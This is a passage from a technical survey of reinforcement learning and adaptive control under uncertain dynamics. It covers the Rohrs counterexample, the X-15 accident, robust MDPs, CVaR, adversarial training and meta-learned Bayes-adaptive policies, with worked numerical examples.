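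None of the damping estimates is useful. The simulator drew the true damping from within 30% of a known nominal value, so guessing the nominal value would give an error of at most 43%. Langschwert and colleagues explain that damping is hard to isolate with any test signal because it has little effect on the data used for the estimate. Two of the ten agents trained on all three parameters learned to apply no voltage, which is safe but provides no information about the parameters. The table excludes these two agents.

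A penalty during training discourages violations but does not guarantee a limit on them. Liu and Khosravi (2026), in *Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design*, instead impose the safety limit on every input. Their method is for stable linear systems in which the effect of each input fades after a known number of steps. The controller starts with a large uncertainty set for the coefficients that link inputs to outputs. At each step it plans several inputs ahead and minimizes

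tracking cost − ω × (information from the planned inputs),

where ω determines how much learning is worth. This is an approximate form of dual control. The planned outputs must stay within the safety limit for every set of coefficients that the controller still considers possible, and the plan must end where a safe continuation exists. The controller applies only the first input, uses the result to update its uncertainty set and plans again.

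The uncertainty set can only shrink, so the controller can gradually use less conservative inputs. Liu and Khosravi prove that, with at least a chosen probability, the outputs stay within the safety limit for the whole deployment. In their simulations, the uncertainty fell sharply once the controller had more observations than unknown coefficients. It fell more slowly when the controller minimized the worst-case tracking cost than when it minimized the expected cost. The bonus for informative inputs doesn't ensure that the uncertainty eventually disappears, so Liu and Khosravi also describe a version that adds small random inputs and tightens the limits to leave room for them.

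Because the system it controls is stable, this method can succeed where the heating device's controller fails. It can stop applying inputs, let the output return to zero, and then continue experimenting with the full safety margin. Liu and Khosravi tested the method only in simulation, and their guarantee assumes normally distributed noise and a correct prior distribution for the coefficients. If the true coefficients lie outside the initial uncertainty set, an input that passes every safety check may still be unsafe.

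## When the real environment lies outside the training range

An estimator trained in simulation depends on its training range, much as Liu and Khosravi's guarantee depends on the initial uncertainty set. The real environment can lie outside that range in two ways. A known parameter may take an unfamiliar value, such as a 12-kilogram payload on a robot that trained with at most 7 kilograms. A correct estimate then exists, but the estimator has never learned to give it. It is also possible that no setting of the parameters reproduces the dynamics, as on a slope when the simulator had only flat floors, so any estimate would be wrong.

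### A longer pole than any in training

Yu and colleagues tested parameter values outside the training range on the cart that swings a pole upright. Starting from the training maximums, they simultaneously increased the pole's length from 0.8 to 1.4 metres and the mass at its tip from 1.0 to 1.9 kilograms. The universal policy performed significantly better with estimated values than with the true ones.

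The policy uses the estimate as a setting that selects one of its learned behaviours, so an inaccurate estimate can work better than the true value. The policy had never received a pole length of 1.4 metres in training, so its response to that value was arbitrary. The estimator had only learned to output lengths up to 0.8 metres, so it probably gave the policy more familiar inputs. Yu and colleagues tentatively suggest that the estimator also varied its output during the swing, switching the policy between learned behaviours to do something none of them could do alone.

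Fixing the policy's inputs at 0.8 metres and 1.0 kilograms, the nearest values in the training range, could separate these explanations. If the policy then did equally well, the advantage would come from avoiding unfamiliar inputs. Yu and colleagues did not report this comparison. Their result also comes from one simulated task in which the equations of motion were still correct, so it provides little evidence about missing dynamics.

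An estimate that helps the policy can still mislead an engineer. For example, a robot might be set to stop when its estimated load exceeds 1.2 kilograms. If the estimator outputs 1.0 kilograms for a load of 1.9 kilograms, the robot will keep working.

### Why an estimate can be confident and wrong

Replacing the single estimate with a belief does not solve the problem, because the probabilities in a belief must add up to 1 over the contexts in the family. Evidence against all of them therefore moves probability to whichever context fits least badly.

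Suppose an agent knows two floors. Sensor readings average 2 on floor A and 3 on floor B, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The agent is actually on a third floor, where readings average 4. Each reading then favours B over A by 1.5 nats on average, compared with 0.5 nats on floor B itself, so the agent becomes confident in B three times as fast as it would if it were really there. After ten readings, the odds in favour of B are typically about 3 million to one.

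The agent could discover this mistake by checking whether the readings fit B at all, which comparing A with B does not do. The average of ten readings has a standard error of 0.32, and here it would typically be more than three standard errors from B's prediction.

When dynamics are missing, even the fit can be perfect. Suppose a wheeled robot of 5 kilograms drives down a slope of about 5 degrees, where gravity adds a forward force of 4 newtons. Its motor pushes with 10 newtons, so it accelerates at 14/5 = 2.8 metres per second squared. An estimator trained on flat floors has learned that mass equals motor force divided by acceleration, and it outputs 3.57 kilograms. This value explains every reading as long as the motor force stays the same:

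| Motor force | Predicted acceleration (3.57 kg, flat floor) | Actual acceleration (5 kg, slope) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 N | 2.8 m/s² | 2.8 m/s² |
| −2 N | −0.56 m/s² | +0.4 m/s² |
| −10 N | −2.8 m/s² | −1.2 m/s² |

When the robot brakes at 10 newtons, it needs 2.3 times the predicted distance to stop. More data from steady driving would make the mass estimate more precise but not more accurate. If each acceleration reading has noise of 0.5 metres per second squared, 100 readings give a 95% confidence interval of about 3.4 to 3.7 kilograms, which is far from the true mass.

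### The Rohrs counterexample

Control engineers debated a similar problem in the 1980s. Adaptive controllers adjust their own settings during operation, and by the end of the 1970s there were proofs that several of them would remain stable. The proofs applied only if the designer knew certain facts about the structure of the controlled system, or plant. A related requirement is that some setting of the controller can reproduce the desired behaviour exactly. Vernade and colleagues compare this to the assumption in reinforcement learning that the available policies include an optimal one.

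Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed what can happen when the assumptions about the plant are wrong. The designer's model of their plant is

dy/dt = −y + 2u,

where y is the output and u the command. The controller does not know the numbers −1 and 2. It sets u = k r − K y, where r is the target signal, and adjusts the gains k and K until the plant behaves like a reference model,

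dy_m/dt = −3 y_m + 3 r.

Gains of k = 1.5 and K = 1 would achieve this exactly if the designer's model were complete. But the real plant has another component between command and output, with the transfer function 229/(s² + 30s + 229). It delays slow signals by about 0.13 seconds and has no effect on a constant signal, so a designer might reasonably leave it out.

In the simplified model, increasing K always makes the plant more stable. In the real plant, the delay eventually turns strong corrections into growing oscillations. The full feedback loop has the characteristic polynomial

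s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458K,

and the Routh-Hurwitz test, a standard stability check, requires 31 × 259 > 229 + 458K. The loop therefore becomes unstable when K exceeds about 17.

The adaptation rule can push K past this limit. It changes K at the rate e × y, where e is the measured output y minus the reference model's output. If the target is zero, the reference model's output is also zero, so e = y. K then changes at the rate y², which is never negative, so K never decreases.

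In a 1,120-second simulation, Rohrs and colleagues added a constant disturbance of 3 to the output. Feedback reduces the measured error to about 3/(1 + 2K), where K is the feedback gain, but never to zero. K therefore keeps growing, at the rate 9/(1 + 2K)², and takes about 800 seconds to rise from its initial value of 0.65 to 17. The output appears settled for a long time while K grows, and then the system becomes unstable.

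A smaller disturbance delays the failure without preventing it. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the remaining disturbance. By the same calculation, a disturbance of 0.3 would cause instability after about 22 hours, so a one-hour test would not reveal it.

Oscillating disturbances also caused drift at every frequency Rohrs and colleagues tried. A target signal oscillating at 16.1 radians per second caused a different failure. At that frequency, the plant's response lags by half a cycle, so corrections reinforce the error, and the system became unstable within a 20-second simulation. A slightly larger signal at 8 radians per second caused no instability.

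In an earlier version with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that existing adaptive algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. In the 1985 version, they accepted these algorithms where engineers could guarantee stability by other means, such as switching to a backup controller.

Karl Johan Åström, in a commentary printed with the paper, attributed the drift to poor excitation. A constant target determines only one parameter, but the controller adjusts two. In this plant, every pair with k = K + 0.5 produces the correct steady output, so gains of 1.5 and 1 give the same steady output as gains of 17.5 and 17. Disturbances can then move the gains along this line until the loop becomes unstable. Åström proposed a sufficiently strong target signal that varies slowly enough not to excite the neglected dynamics. If the signal is not informative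 enough, the controller can add a test signal or stop adapting.

The drift requires an algorithm that accumulates corrections over time. Yu's estimator has fixed weights and uses only a few steps of history, so it can't drift this way, though it can still be wrong. An agent that keeps learning during deployment is closer to Rohrs's controller.

### Limiting the adaptation

A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is below a threshold. In the example with a disturbance of 3, a threshold of 0.5 would stop K at 2.5, well below the limit of 17. A threshold of 0.05 would not stop K until 29.5, which is above the limit. The designer therefore needs to know roughly how large disturbances can be, and has to accept that errors below the threshold will go uncorrected.

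Projection keeps the parameters inside a chosen set by cancelling any part of an update that would take them outside it. Limiting K to 5 would prevent the failure in this example. The safe limit depends on the neglected dynamics, so choosing it requires at least some knowledge of them. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used a form of projection to obtain robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose states the controller can measure.

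The designer can also slow the adaptation. Reducing the rate to a tenth would extend the 800 seconds to more than two hours, but K would still drift, and the controller would recover more slowly from a real change. Slower adaptation also helps in digital controllers, where large updates can themselves cause instability. Vernade and colleagues note that rigorous proofs for such controllers typically require sufficiently small adaptation gains, projection or similar changes.

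These remedies limit the damage from a wrong model but do not correct the model. According to Vernade and colleagues, projection keeps the parameters bounded but can leave a persistent error whose size depends on unknown quantities. They cite newer dead-zone methods that make this error arbitrarily small even when the parameters are very uncertain.

### The X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3, an experimental rocket plane, broke apart in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

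The controller, the Minneapolis Honeywell MH-96, adjusted its feedback gains because the effect of the aircraft's control surfaces varied greatly with speed and angle of attack. It made these adjustments by a fixed rule, not by reinforcement learning. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) explains that the MH-96 monitored its own output for oscillations at frequencies where instability was likely. It lowered the gains when such oscillations appeared and otherwise raised them, so they stayed close to the limit of stability. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two X-15s with fixed gains.

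The accident began when a motor in an experiment on the right wingtip produced electrical arcing one minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet (27 kilometres), according to a NASA presentation. Dydek and colleagues reconstructed the later events from radio conversations. Adams switched to backup systems, and a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre became excessive. The aircraft's heading drifted, and at its peak altitude of 266,000 feet (81 kilometres) it pointed 15 degrees to the right of its path. It then entered a spin at five times the speed of sound.

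Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet (36 kilometres), but the aircraft was diving upside down. The MH-96 began to oscillate, which prevented further recovery. The aircraft broke apart under forces of 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways.

NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* agrees that the controller contributed to the accident and that the electrical fault started it. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) also blame instrument failures and poor design of the pilot's interface, which affected his decisions. The accident board found that the cockpit instruments had worked properly, but a history published by NASA (2015) describes electrical irregularities that made the inertial flight instruments unreliable and may have disoriented Adams.

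The controller's exact role is also uncertain. Dydek and colleagues simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. The simulation reproduced the heading drift, the spin and the controller's oscillation, but not the excessive wing rocking or the recovery from the spin. They assumed the 80% figure, which is hard to reconcile with their account of the flight, in which the fault only slightly degraded control.

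Dydek and colleagues also designed a modern adaptive controller that recovered from the same simulated failure, and concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with it. That conclusion is too strong, because the simulated failure was an unknown loss of control effectiveness, which they had designed the controller to handle. The test shows that the controller can handle a fault included in its model, but the accident also involved unreliable or misread instruments and a pilot under extreme stress.

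### Detecting an unfamiliar environment

An agent could try to recognize that its environment is unfamiliar, which is called out-of-distribution detection, and then stop relying on its estimate. A common approach is to train several networks on the same task and treat disagreement between them as a warning. The networks start from different random weights, so they tend to agree where the training data determined their outputs and differ elsewhere.

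*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to decide whether a policy is ready for deployment. It trains an ensemble of critics, networks that predict the return from a given state and action, to be accurate on data from a normal simulator. An extra loss term discourages the critics from accurately fitting data from a simulator with altered parameters, which should make them disagree in unfamiliar conditions.

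The critics then evaluate a small set of data from the real environment. If their predictions vary by less than a threshold, the policy is ready. Otherwise, training widens the range of simulated parameters, retrains the policy and critics, and repeats the check. If the disagreement never falls below the threshold, Danesh and colleagues recommend stopping and revising the simulator or the data. They report reliable detection and better performance than the baselines on simulated tasks and a four-legged robot.

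The theoretical argument for the detector is weaker. It rests on two claims. The first is that any change in the parameters outside the training range changes the true expected returns by at least an amount proportional to the size of the change. The second is that the critics' disagreement will reliably reveal this. The cart with doubled mass and motor strength is a harmless counterexample to the first claim. The second claim has a more serious problem, because a change in the true returns does not force the critics to disagree. The extra term pushes each critic away from its own training target, not away from the other critics, so they could all become wrong in the same direction.

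The robot on the slope shows how an entire ensemble can fail. Five estimators trained on flat floors from different random weights would all learn to divide force by acceleration, and on the slope all five would output about 3.57 kilograms. Their disagreement would be close to zero because the training data determined the answer for this input precisely. A detector that looks for unusual inputs would miss the slope too, since a 3.57-kilogram robot on a flat floor produces the same record. Disagreement can reveal a lack of relevant training data, but not a false assumption that every member learned from the same simulator.

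Training on altered environments helps only if the alterations resemble the real change. If the designer varies mass and friction but never the slope, there is no particular reason to expect the critics' estimates to differ on a slope.

Checking predictions against what happens can reveal errors that the whole ensemble shares, but this also has limits. An overall error threshold could have missed the loss of grip on Domberg and Schildbach's model car, because the average prediction error barely changed. The robot on the slope would pass any prediction test as long as its motor force stayed at 10 newtons.

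Changing the action can make the mismatch visible. If the robot brakes gently at 2 newtons, the flat-floor model predicts that it will slow down, but on the slope it keeps speeding up. With the same sensor noise as before, by Wald's formula, about four readings are enough to distinguish the slope from a flat floor with an error probability of 0.001. If the robot instead increased its motor force from 10 to 12 newtons, the same test would take about 135 readings. Gentle braking is also safer, as long as the robot has room to stop.

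Passing such a test supports the model only for actions similar to those the robot tried. Failing it shows that the estimate is unreliable but not what the correct model is. The robot then needs a fallback that works without the estimate, such as the stable backup controller that Rohrs and colleagues recommended.

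## Robust policies that plan for the worst case

A fallback that works without an estimate has to perform acceptably in every context the robot could plausibly be in. Robust policies are designed to do this by performing as well as possible in the worst, or nearly worst, contexts in an uncertainty set.

### The robust Markov decision process

An ordinary Markov decision process has one distribution P(s′ | s, a) over next states for each state s and action a. A robust Markov decision process has a set of distributions, 𝒫(s, a), any of which might be the true one. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, developed the theory at about the same time, and both journal versions appeared in 2005. They treat planning as a game in which the agent chooses a policy, and an imaginary opponent,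 nature, then chooses the dynamics that give this policy the lowest return.

The value V(s) of a state is the highest expected return that the agent can guarantee from s onwards. It satisfies the robust Bellman equation,

V(s) = maxₐ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ].

Without the minimum, this is the equation for an ordinary Markov decision process. Suppose an action reaches a goal worth 100 with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and otherwise ends in a ditch worth nothing. The worst case is 0.7, so the action is worth 70, ignoring the discount. A slower action that always earns 75 is then the better choice, even though the first action would be worth 80 at the middle of the range.

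To solve the equation, a computer starts with any guess for V and repeatedly applies the right-hand side to every state. Each sweep shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so with γ = 0.9 it takes 44 sweeps to remove 99% of it. Nilim and El Ghaoui concluded that robustness requires practically no extra computation. Iyengar, however, found that although robust and ordinary planning both needed about 150 sweeps, the robust version took nearly twice as long with 500 states and almost five times as long with 2,000. He called these timings preliminary and had not optimized the code.

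### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation assumes that nature chooses the dynamics at each state and action independently of its choices elsewhere. This assumption is called rectangularity because, if we plot two uncertain probabilities from different state-action pairs against each other, the possible values fill a rectangle. Any value of one can occur with any value of the other. Nature's problem therefore splits into many small ones, which a computer can solve one at a time.

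The rectangularity assumption fails when a single hidden parameter governs every state. For example, a drone with an unknown load has to cross a windy valley and then climb a steep slope. The direct route is worth 100 before losses, but a lightly loaded drone loses 30 in the wind and a heavily loaded one loses 30 on the slope, so the route is worth 70 with either load. In a rectangular model, the load can be light in the valley and heavy on the slope, which lowers the calculated worst case to 40. If a detour is always worth 60, a drone that plans with this model takes the detour and gets 10 less than it would have on the direct route.

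Iyengar's own counterexample uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The probability of red is exactly one third. But if the mix may differ between the announcement and the final colour, the probability of red can be anything from one ninth to 1.

Rectangularity also allows nature to change the dynamics whenever the agent returns to a state. Iyengar proved that this freedom makes no difference against a stationary policy, one that responds to a given state the same way every time, because the worst-case dynamics are then fixed as well. The drone's problem remains, since it comes from two different states. Iyengar also points out that a stationary policy is not generally the best choice against dynamics that are unknown but fixed, because earlier transitions carry information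 about later ones and a better policy uses that history.

Whether rectangularity is realistic depends partly on how quickly the agent returns to the same state. In Iyengar's example, enough time passes before a driver returns to a junction that the traffic may well have changed, but data on a computer network can return to a node long before network conditions change.

Dropping rectangularity removes the exaggeration but makes the calculation much harder. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the general problem is strongly NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time. The Bellman sweeps also lose the shrinking property that makes them converge. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes the same trade-off between less conservative values and harder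 problems.

One unknown mass is far from the hardest case, because with ten candidate masses, evaluating a given stationary policy takes only ten ordinary calculations. Finding the best policy for the worst of the ten is more difficult, because the shared mass couples the states and the computer can no longer solve each one separately. According to *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026), this coupling arises in many applications, wherever a few shared factors determine the transitions. Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), cover several intermediate models that keep part of the coupling. In one of them, r-rectangularity, a small number of underlying factors determine all the transition probabilities.

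*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) takes another intermediate approach by limiting how fast nature can change the environment. Parameters such as a pendulum's mass and rod length may change by at most L per step. If the agent can observe the parameters, they become part of the state and a convergent Bellman equation exists again. If it cannot, a stationary optimal policy may not exist, so one version of the method gives the policy its previous state and action as a partial substitute for the parameters. In simulated control tasks, Zouitine and colleagues report better results than earlier robust methods when the changes obeyed the limit, without a loss of robustness on the usual benchmarks.

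### Between the average and the worst case

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is less extreme than the worst case. For a fraction α, it is the average return over the worst α of cases:

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du,

where q(u) is the return that a fraction u of cases fall below. Suppose a policy earns 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 in ten equally likely environments. Its mean return is 5.5 and its worst is 1. At α = 0.2, CVaR averages the two lowest returns, which gives 1.5. A second policy that earns 5 in every environment has a lower mean, but a higher CVaR for every α below 0.9.

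CVaR can also be described as a game with a weaker opponent. The opponent can change the probabilities of the environments, but can't multiply any of them by more than 1/α. At α = 0.2 the limit is fivefold, so the opponent does the most harm by giving each of the two worst environments a probability of 50%. Xu and colleagues call a model distributionally robust when its distribution over environments is uncertain, and report that such models tend to produce less conservative policies.

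Unlike the worst-case objective, CVaR depends on how common the designer thinks each environment is. If icy floors make up 10% of the training distribution, they can account for half of the CVaR at α = 0.2. If they make up 1%, they account for at most a twentieth, and a policy that always falls on ice may still score well.

### Three ways to train

The sweeps described above visit every state in turn, which is impossible for a robot whose joint angles vary continuously. Researchers instead train neural networks in a simulator and control which conditions the networks train on.

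Domain randomization, the simplest method, updates the policy to increase its average return over the randomly drawn settings, which corresponds to α = 1. The name comes from 2017 work by Tobin and colleagues.

EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced in 2016, concentrates on the bad episodes:

1. Draw a batch of simulator settings from the training distribution.
2. Run the current policy in each setting and record the return.
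3. Keep only the worst fraction ε of the episodes, for example 10%.
4. Update the policy to do better in those episodes, then start again with a new batch.

Here ε plays the role of α. Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the method on a simulated one-legged hopper. Policies trained with a single torso mass did well near that mass and poorly elsewhere, while the EPOpt policy hopped well across the whole range of masses. In another test, the training robots differed in friction, damping and joint inertia but all had the same torso mass. The resulting policy still tolerated a broad range of masses, so robust training can sometimes protect against a change the designer did not include.

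To train for the worst case, EPOpt at ε = 10% discards nine of every ten episodes, so each update is noisier or requires more episodes. With only one episode per setting, it also cannot distinguish a difficult context from an unlucky start. Noisier training could be one reason why extra pessimism did not help Xie and colleagues' robust method in the obstacle task.

Adversarial training replaces the random draws with a second agent. In the version that Pinto and colleagues published in 2017, robust adversarial reinforcement learning, the adversary pushes the robot at chosen points, such as its feet, and earns reward when the robot does badly. Training alternates between two steps:

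1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the robot's policy to increase its return.
2. Hold the policy fixed and train the adversary to reduce that return, within a limit on its force.

On simulated walking, hopping and balancing tasks, policies trained with an adversary performed better under changes in mass and friction than policies trained without one. They also performed at least roughly as well without any disturbance.

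The limit on the adversary's force defines the uncertainty set, but this set may not match any real variation. For example, an adversary can push a robot forward when it leans forward and backward when it leans back, which no fixed payload could do. Rectangular uncertainty sets have a similar problem. A policy may also learn to resist one particular adversary and remain vulnerable to others, so Vinitsky and colleagues proposed in 2020 to train against a population of adversaries.

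### How the trained policies compare

Robust training does not reliably beat ordinary training. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) tested both kinds of adversarial training on a simulated cart balancing a pole. It compared them with soft actor-critic and proximal policy optimization, another standard algorithm, both trained without disturbances.

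When random noise affected the motor commands, the policy trained against a single adversary scored highest. When a constant force was added to the commands, proximal policy optimization maintained its performance at forces up to about 5 newtons, much more than the other methods tolerated. It was also the most robust overall to sudden, sustained disturbances. The two adversarial methods had no significant advantage against random pushes on the pole.

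Glossop's tests are only indirect evidence about environment variation, because the cart and pole kept the same masses and lengths throughout. Every test run also began from the same state. The score is flawed too, because it averages the penalty over the steps a policy completes, so a policy that fails quickly can score higher than one that lasts longer but performs poorly. Glossop noticed this with soft actor-critic under strong disturbances.

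More recent results have not established that robust training works better. Gu and colleagues ran standard and robust algorithms on their 2025 benchmark, *Robust Gymnasium*, and found significant weaknesses in both. The failures with heavier carts in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2025, are consistent with this. Because such comparisons use different disturbances, uncertainty sets and amounts of training, a high rank in one does little to predict performance under another kind of change.

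### The price of caution

The width of the uncertainty set can matter more than the training algorithm. Consider a wheeled robot that drives round a flat bend with a radius of 10 metres. Its highest safe speed is √(μ g r), where μ is the friction coefficient, g the acceleration due to gravity and r the radius. A robust policy that can't tell floors apart has to use the safe speed for the most slippery floor in its set:

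| Lowest friction in the set | Speed in every bend | Share of the safe speed at friction 0.9 | Outcome at friction 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7.7 m/s | 82% | Slides off |
| 0.3 | 5.4 m/s | 58% | Just holds the bend |
| 0.1 | 3.1 m/s | 33% | Holds with room to spare |

A robust policy plans for the worst case within a set of environments that the designer chooses. If the set is too narrow, the robot can slip on a floor that the designer left out. Making the set too wide causes the robot to take every bend very slowly, because its policy allows for ice it may never meet.

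A set of contexts can even be so wide that worst-case return no longer distinguishes between policies. If every policy gets zero return in one of the contexts, they all have the same worst-case return of zero. Minimizing the largest regret avoids this problem, because even the oracle policy gets zero return in that context, so every policy's regret there is zero.

If the uncertainty comes from limited data, a statistical confidence level can determine the size of the uncertainty set. Iyengar, like Nilim and El Ghaoui, builds the set from all distributions within a fixed Kullback-Leibler divergence of the estimate. For an action with two possible outcomes and 95% confidence, the limit is about 1.92/n after n observed transitions. If the action failed in 10% of those transitions, the highest failure probability in the set is about 16% when n is 100 and about 12% when n is 1,000.

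This calculation accounts only for sampling error, not for errors in the simulator such as the wrong friction. A designer who wants protection against a different environment has to use judgement to decide how much to widen the set.

Planning for the worst case can sacrifice only a modest amount of reward. In small numerical examples with 95% confidence sets, Iyengar's robust policies earned about 15% less than ordinary ones when the estimated probabilities were correct. Under the worst probabilities in those sets, they earned more than 2.5 times as much. The two kinds of policy differed in only a few critical states, so the robust ones were cautious only there. The robot on the unknown floor can't confine its caution to a few states, because friction limits its speed in every bend.

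### When no fixed gain works

Sometimes no amount of caution helps, because different contexts require opposite actions. Take a system with

x′ = 2x + bu,

where x is the deviation to correct, u is the command, and b is either 1 or −1. The agent doesn't know which way its command pushes. With a fixed gain k and u = −kx, the next deviation is (2 − k)x if b is 1 and (2 + k)x if b is −1. The first system is stable only for gains between 1 and 3, and the second only for gains between −3 and −1. No gain stabilizes both, however long the training.

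A policy that observes one response can solve the problem. Starting from x = 1, it applies a small test command of 0.1. The next deviation is 2.1 if b is 1 and 1.9 if b is −1. This determines b, and the command u = −2x/b then brings the deviation to zero. If the policy had instead applied u = −2 immediately, on the assumption that b was 1, the deviation would have increased to 4 if b was actually −1. Sensor noise would require a larger test command, or several.

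This limit depends on the gain being fixed. An agent with only a clock could alternate between gains of 2 and −2. One of the two commands always brings the deviation to zero, so the agent stabilizes both systems without ever learning which one it has. But the other command multiplies any new disturbance by four. If random disturbances with variance 1 arrive at every step, the deviation has an average variance of 9, compared with 1 for a policy designed for the true value of b.

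### Memory in linear control

*Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies how much more a linear controller can do with memory. The controllers compute each command as a weighted sum of the current state and a fixed number of earlier ones. As in domain randomization, training minimizes the average cost over randomly sampled systems. The cost grows with the square of the deviation and of the command. Because one unstable system makes the average infinite, minimizing it still rules out failure in any of the sampled systems.

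In their first example, the command always pushes the same way but the system's own dynamics are uncertain:

x′ = ax + u, with a equal to 1.1 or −1.1.

Again no fixed gain works, but the command u = −0.21 × (the previous x) stabilizes both systems. The deviation keeps its sign between steps if a is positive and alternates in sign if a is negative. The controller can therefore use the previous deviation to push in the right direction without explicitly estimating a.

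Fujinami and colleagues prove that gradient-based training finds the best controller of this type for the sampled systems under two main conditions. The systems must be sufficiently similar, and training must start from a controller that already stabilizes all of them at no more than eight times the lowest possible cost. The proof requires the systems to be more similar as the memory gets longer, but the example suggests that controllers with longer memory can handle larger differences. Fujinami and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, so the similarity requirement may come more from the proof than from the problem itself.

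No general procedure can determine in advance how much memory a controller will need for three or more systems. The training algorithm therefore starts without memory and adds one earlier state whenever progress stalls. In a simulation with ten linearized pendulums, whose masses and lengths ranged from 0.5 to 5, the cost began to fall substantially once the controller used the current state and four earlier ones.

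Linear memory does not solve the problem of the unknown sign, however. Fujinami and colleagues give the example x′ = x + bu, with b equal to 1.1 or −1.1, and state that no linear controller stabilizes both systems, with or without memory. A short argument shows why the same is true of x′ = 2x + bu. The behaviour of a linear controller and the system together depends on the roots of a polynomial,

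(z − 2) D(z) − b N(z),

where D contains the controller's weights on past commands and N its weights on current and past states. The combination is stable only if every root has a size below 1. At z = 2 the first term disappears and leaves −bN(2), which has opposite signs for the two values of b. For very large z, the polynomial is positive in both cases. For one of the two systems it must therefore cross zero somewhere above 2, or at exactly 2 if N(2) is zero. In that system the deviation can at least double at every step, so the controller does no better than one that applies no command at all.

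This limit applies to controllers with fixed linear weights, and Fujinami and colleagues suggest using nonlinear controllers to overcome it. The policy that solved the sign problem was nonlinear because it had to divide the observed effect of its command by the command to find b. A neural network with memory can learn to do the same.

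## Meta-learned policies that carry a belief about the environment

A designer had to choose the test command for the policy that solved the sign problem. A meta-learned policy has to discover such tests during training, and learns only those that raise its later return. Feldbaum had already described the ideal by including the probability distribution over the unknowns in the state. In reinforcement learning, the same idea leads to the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process.

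### Making the belief part of the state

A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process replaces the state s with the pair (s, b), where the belief b assigns a probability b(c) to each context c. When action a leads from s to s′, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each context by how strongly that context predicted the outcome:

b′(c) = b(c) Pᶜ(s′ | s, a) / Σₖ b(k) Pᵏ(s′ | s, a).

If rewards depend on the context, they count as evidence in the same way. The denominator is the probability of reaching s′ given everything the agent knows. The pair (s, b) therefore has known transition probabilities even though the context is unknown, so the agent faces an ordinary planning problem whose solution is the Bayes-optimal policy. Hallak's objection to including the context in the state does not apply, because the belief changes during the episode.

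The delivery drone, for example, starts with a probability of 0.7 that its battery is healthy. If it then gets a voltage reading that is twice as likely with a worn battery, the weights become 0.7 × 1 for healthy and 0.3 × 2 for worn, and the probability of a healthy battery falls to 0.54. The short route is now worth 40 × 0.54 ≈ 21.5, so the drone should take the long route, which is worth 25. The reading was valuable because it changed the drone's choice. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) explains that a Bayes-optimal policy reduces its uncertainty only as far as this increases its expected return in the time available.

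Finding this policy exactly is impractical except in very small problems, so many agents use simpler methods. Some act on their single best estimate of the context. Others use posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one context at random from its belief, follows the best policy for that context, usually for a whole episode, and then draws again from the updated belief.

Neither shortcut would make the drone test its battery. A drone that knows its battery is healthy takes the short route, and one that knows it is worn takes the long route. Testing is useful only to a drone that doesn't know. If the test costs 2, the expected returns are:

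| Method | What the drone does | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Single best estimate | Takes the short route | 28.0 |
| Posterior sampling | Takes the short route with probability 0.7, otherwise the long one | 27.1 |
| Bayes-optimal policy | Tests, then chooses | 33.5 |

Zintgraf and colleagues show a similar difference in a grid of 25 cells with a hidden goal. The Bayes-optimal policy searches the possible cells systematically and matches the oracle policy from the second episode onward. Posterior sampling heads for one randomly chosen cell after another, often crossing cells it has already ruled out, and needs six episodes to match the oracle.

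### Recurrent policies

Meta-learning can approximate the Bayes-optimal policy without planning over beliefs. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used a recurrent neural network, whose hidden state carries information from one step to the next. At each step the network receives the current state, its previous action and reward, and a signal for whether the episode has ended.

Each training trial consists of several episodes in one randomly drawn environment. The network's hidden state carries over between episodes and resets when a new trial begins. A standard algorithm adjusts the weights to increase total reward over the trial. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes this as slow learning in the weights and fast adaptation in the hidden state. At deployment the weights stay fixed and only the hidden state changes.

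This procedure does not explicitly compute a belief, but training favors networks that track one, because the Bayes-optimal policy earns the highest average reward over the training distribution. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using prediction tasks and repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved like Bayes-optimal ones, and the internal computations of the two kinds of agent were similar enough that one could approximately simulate the other.

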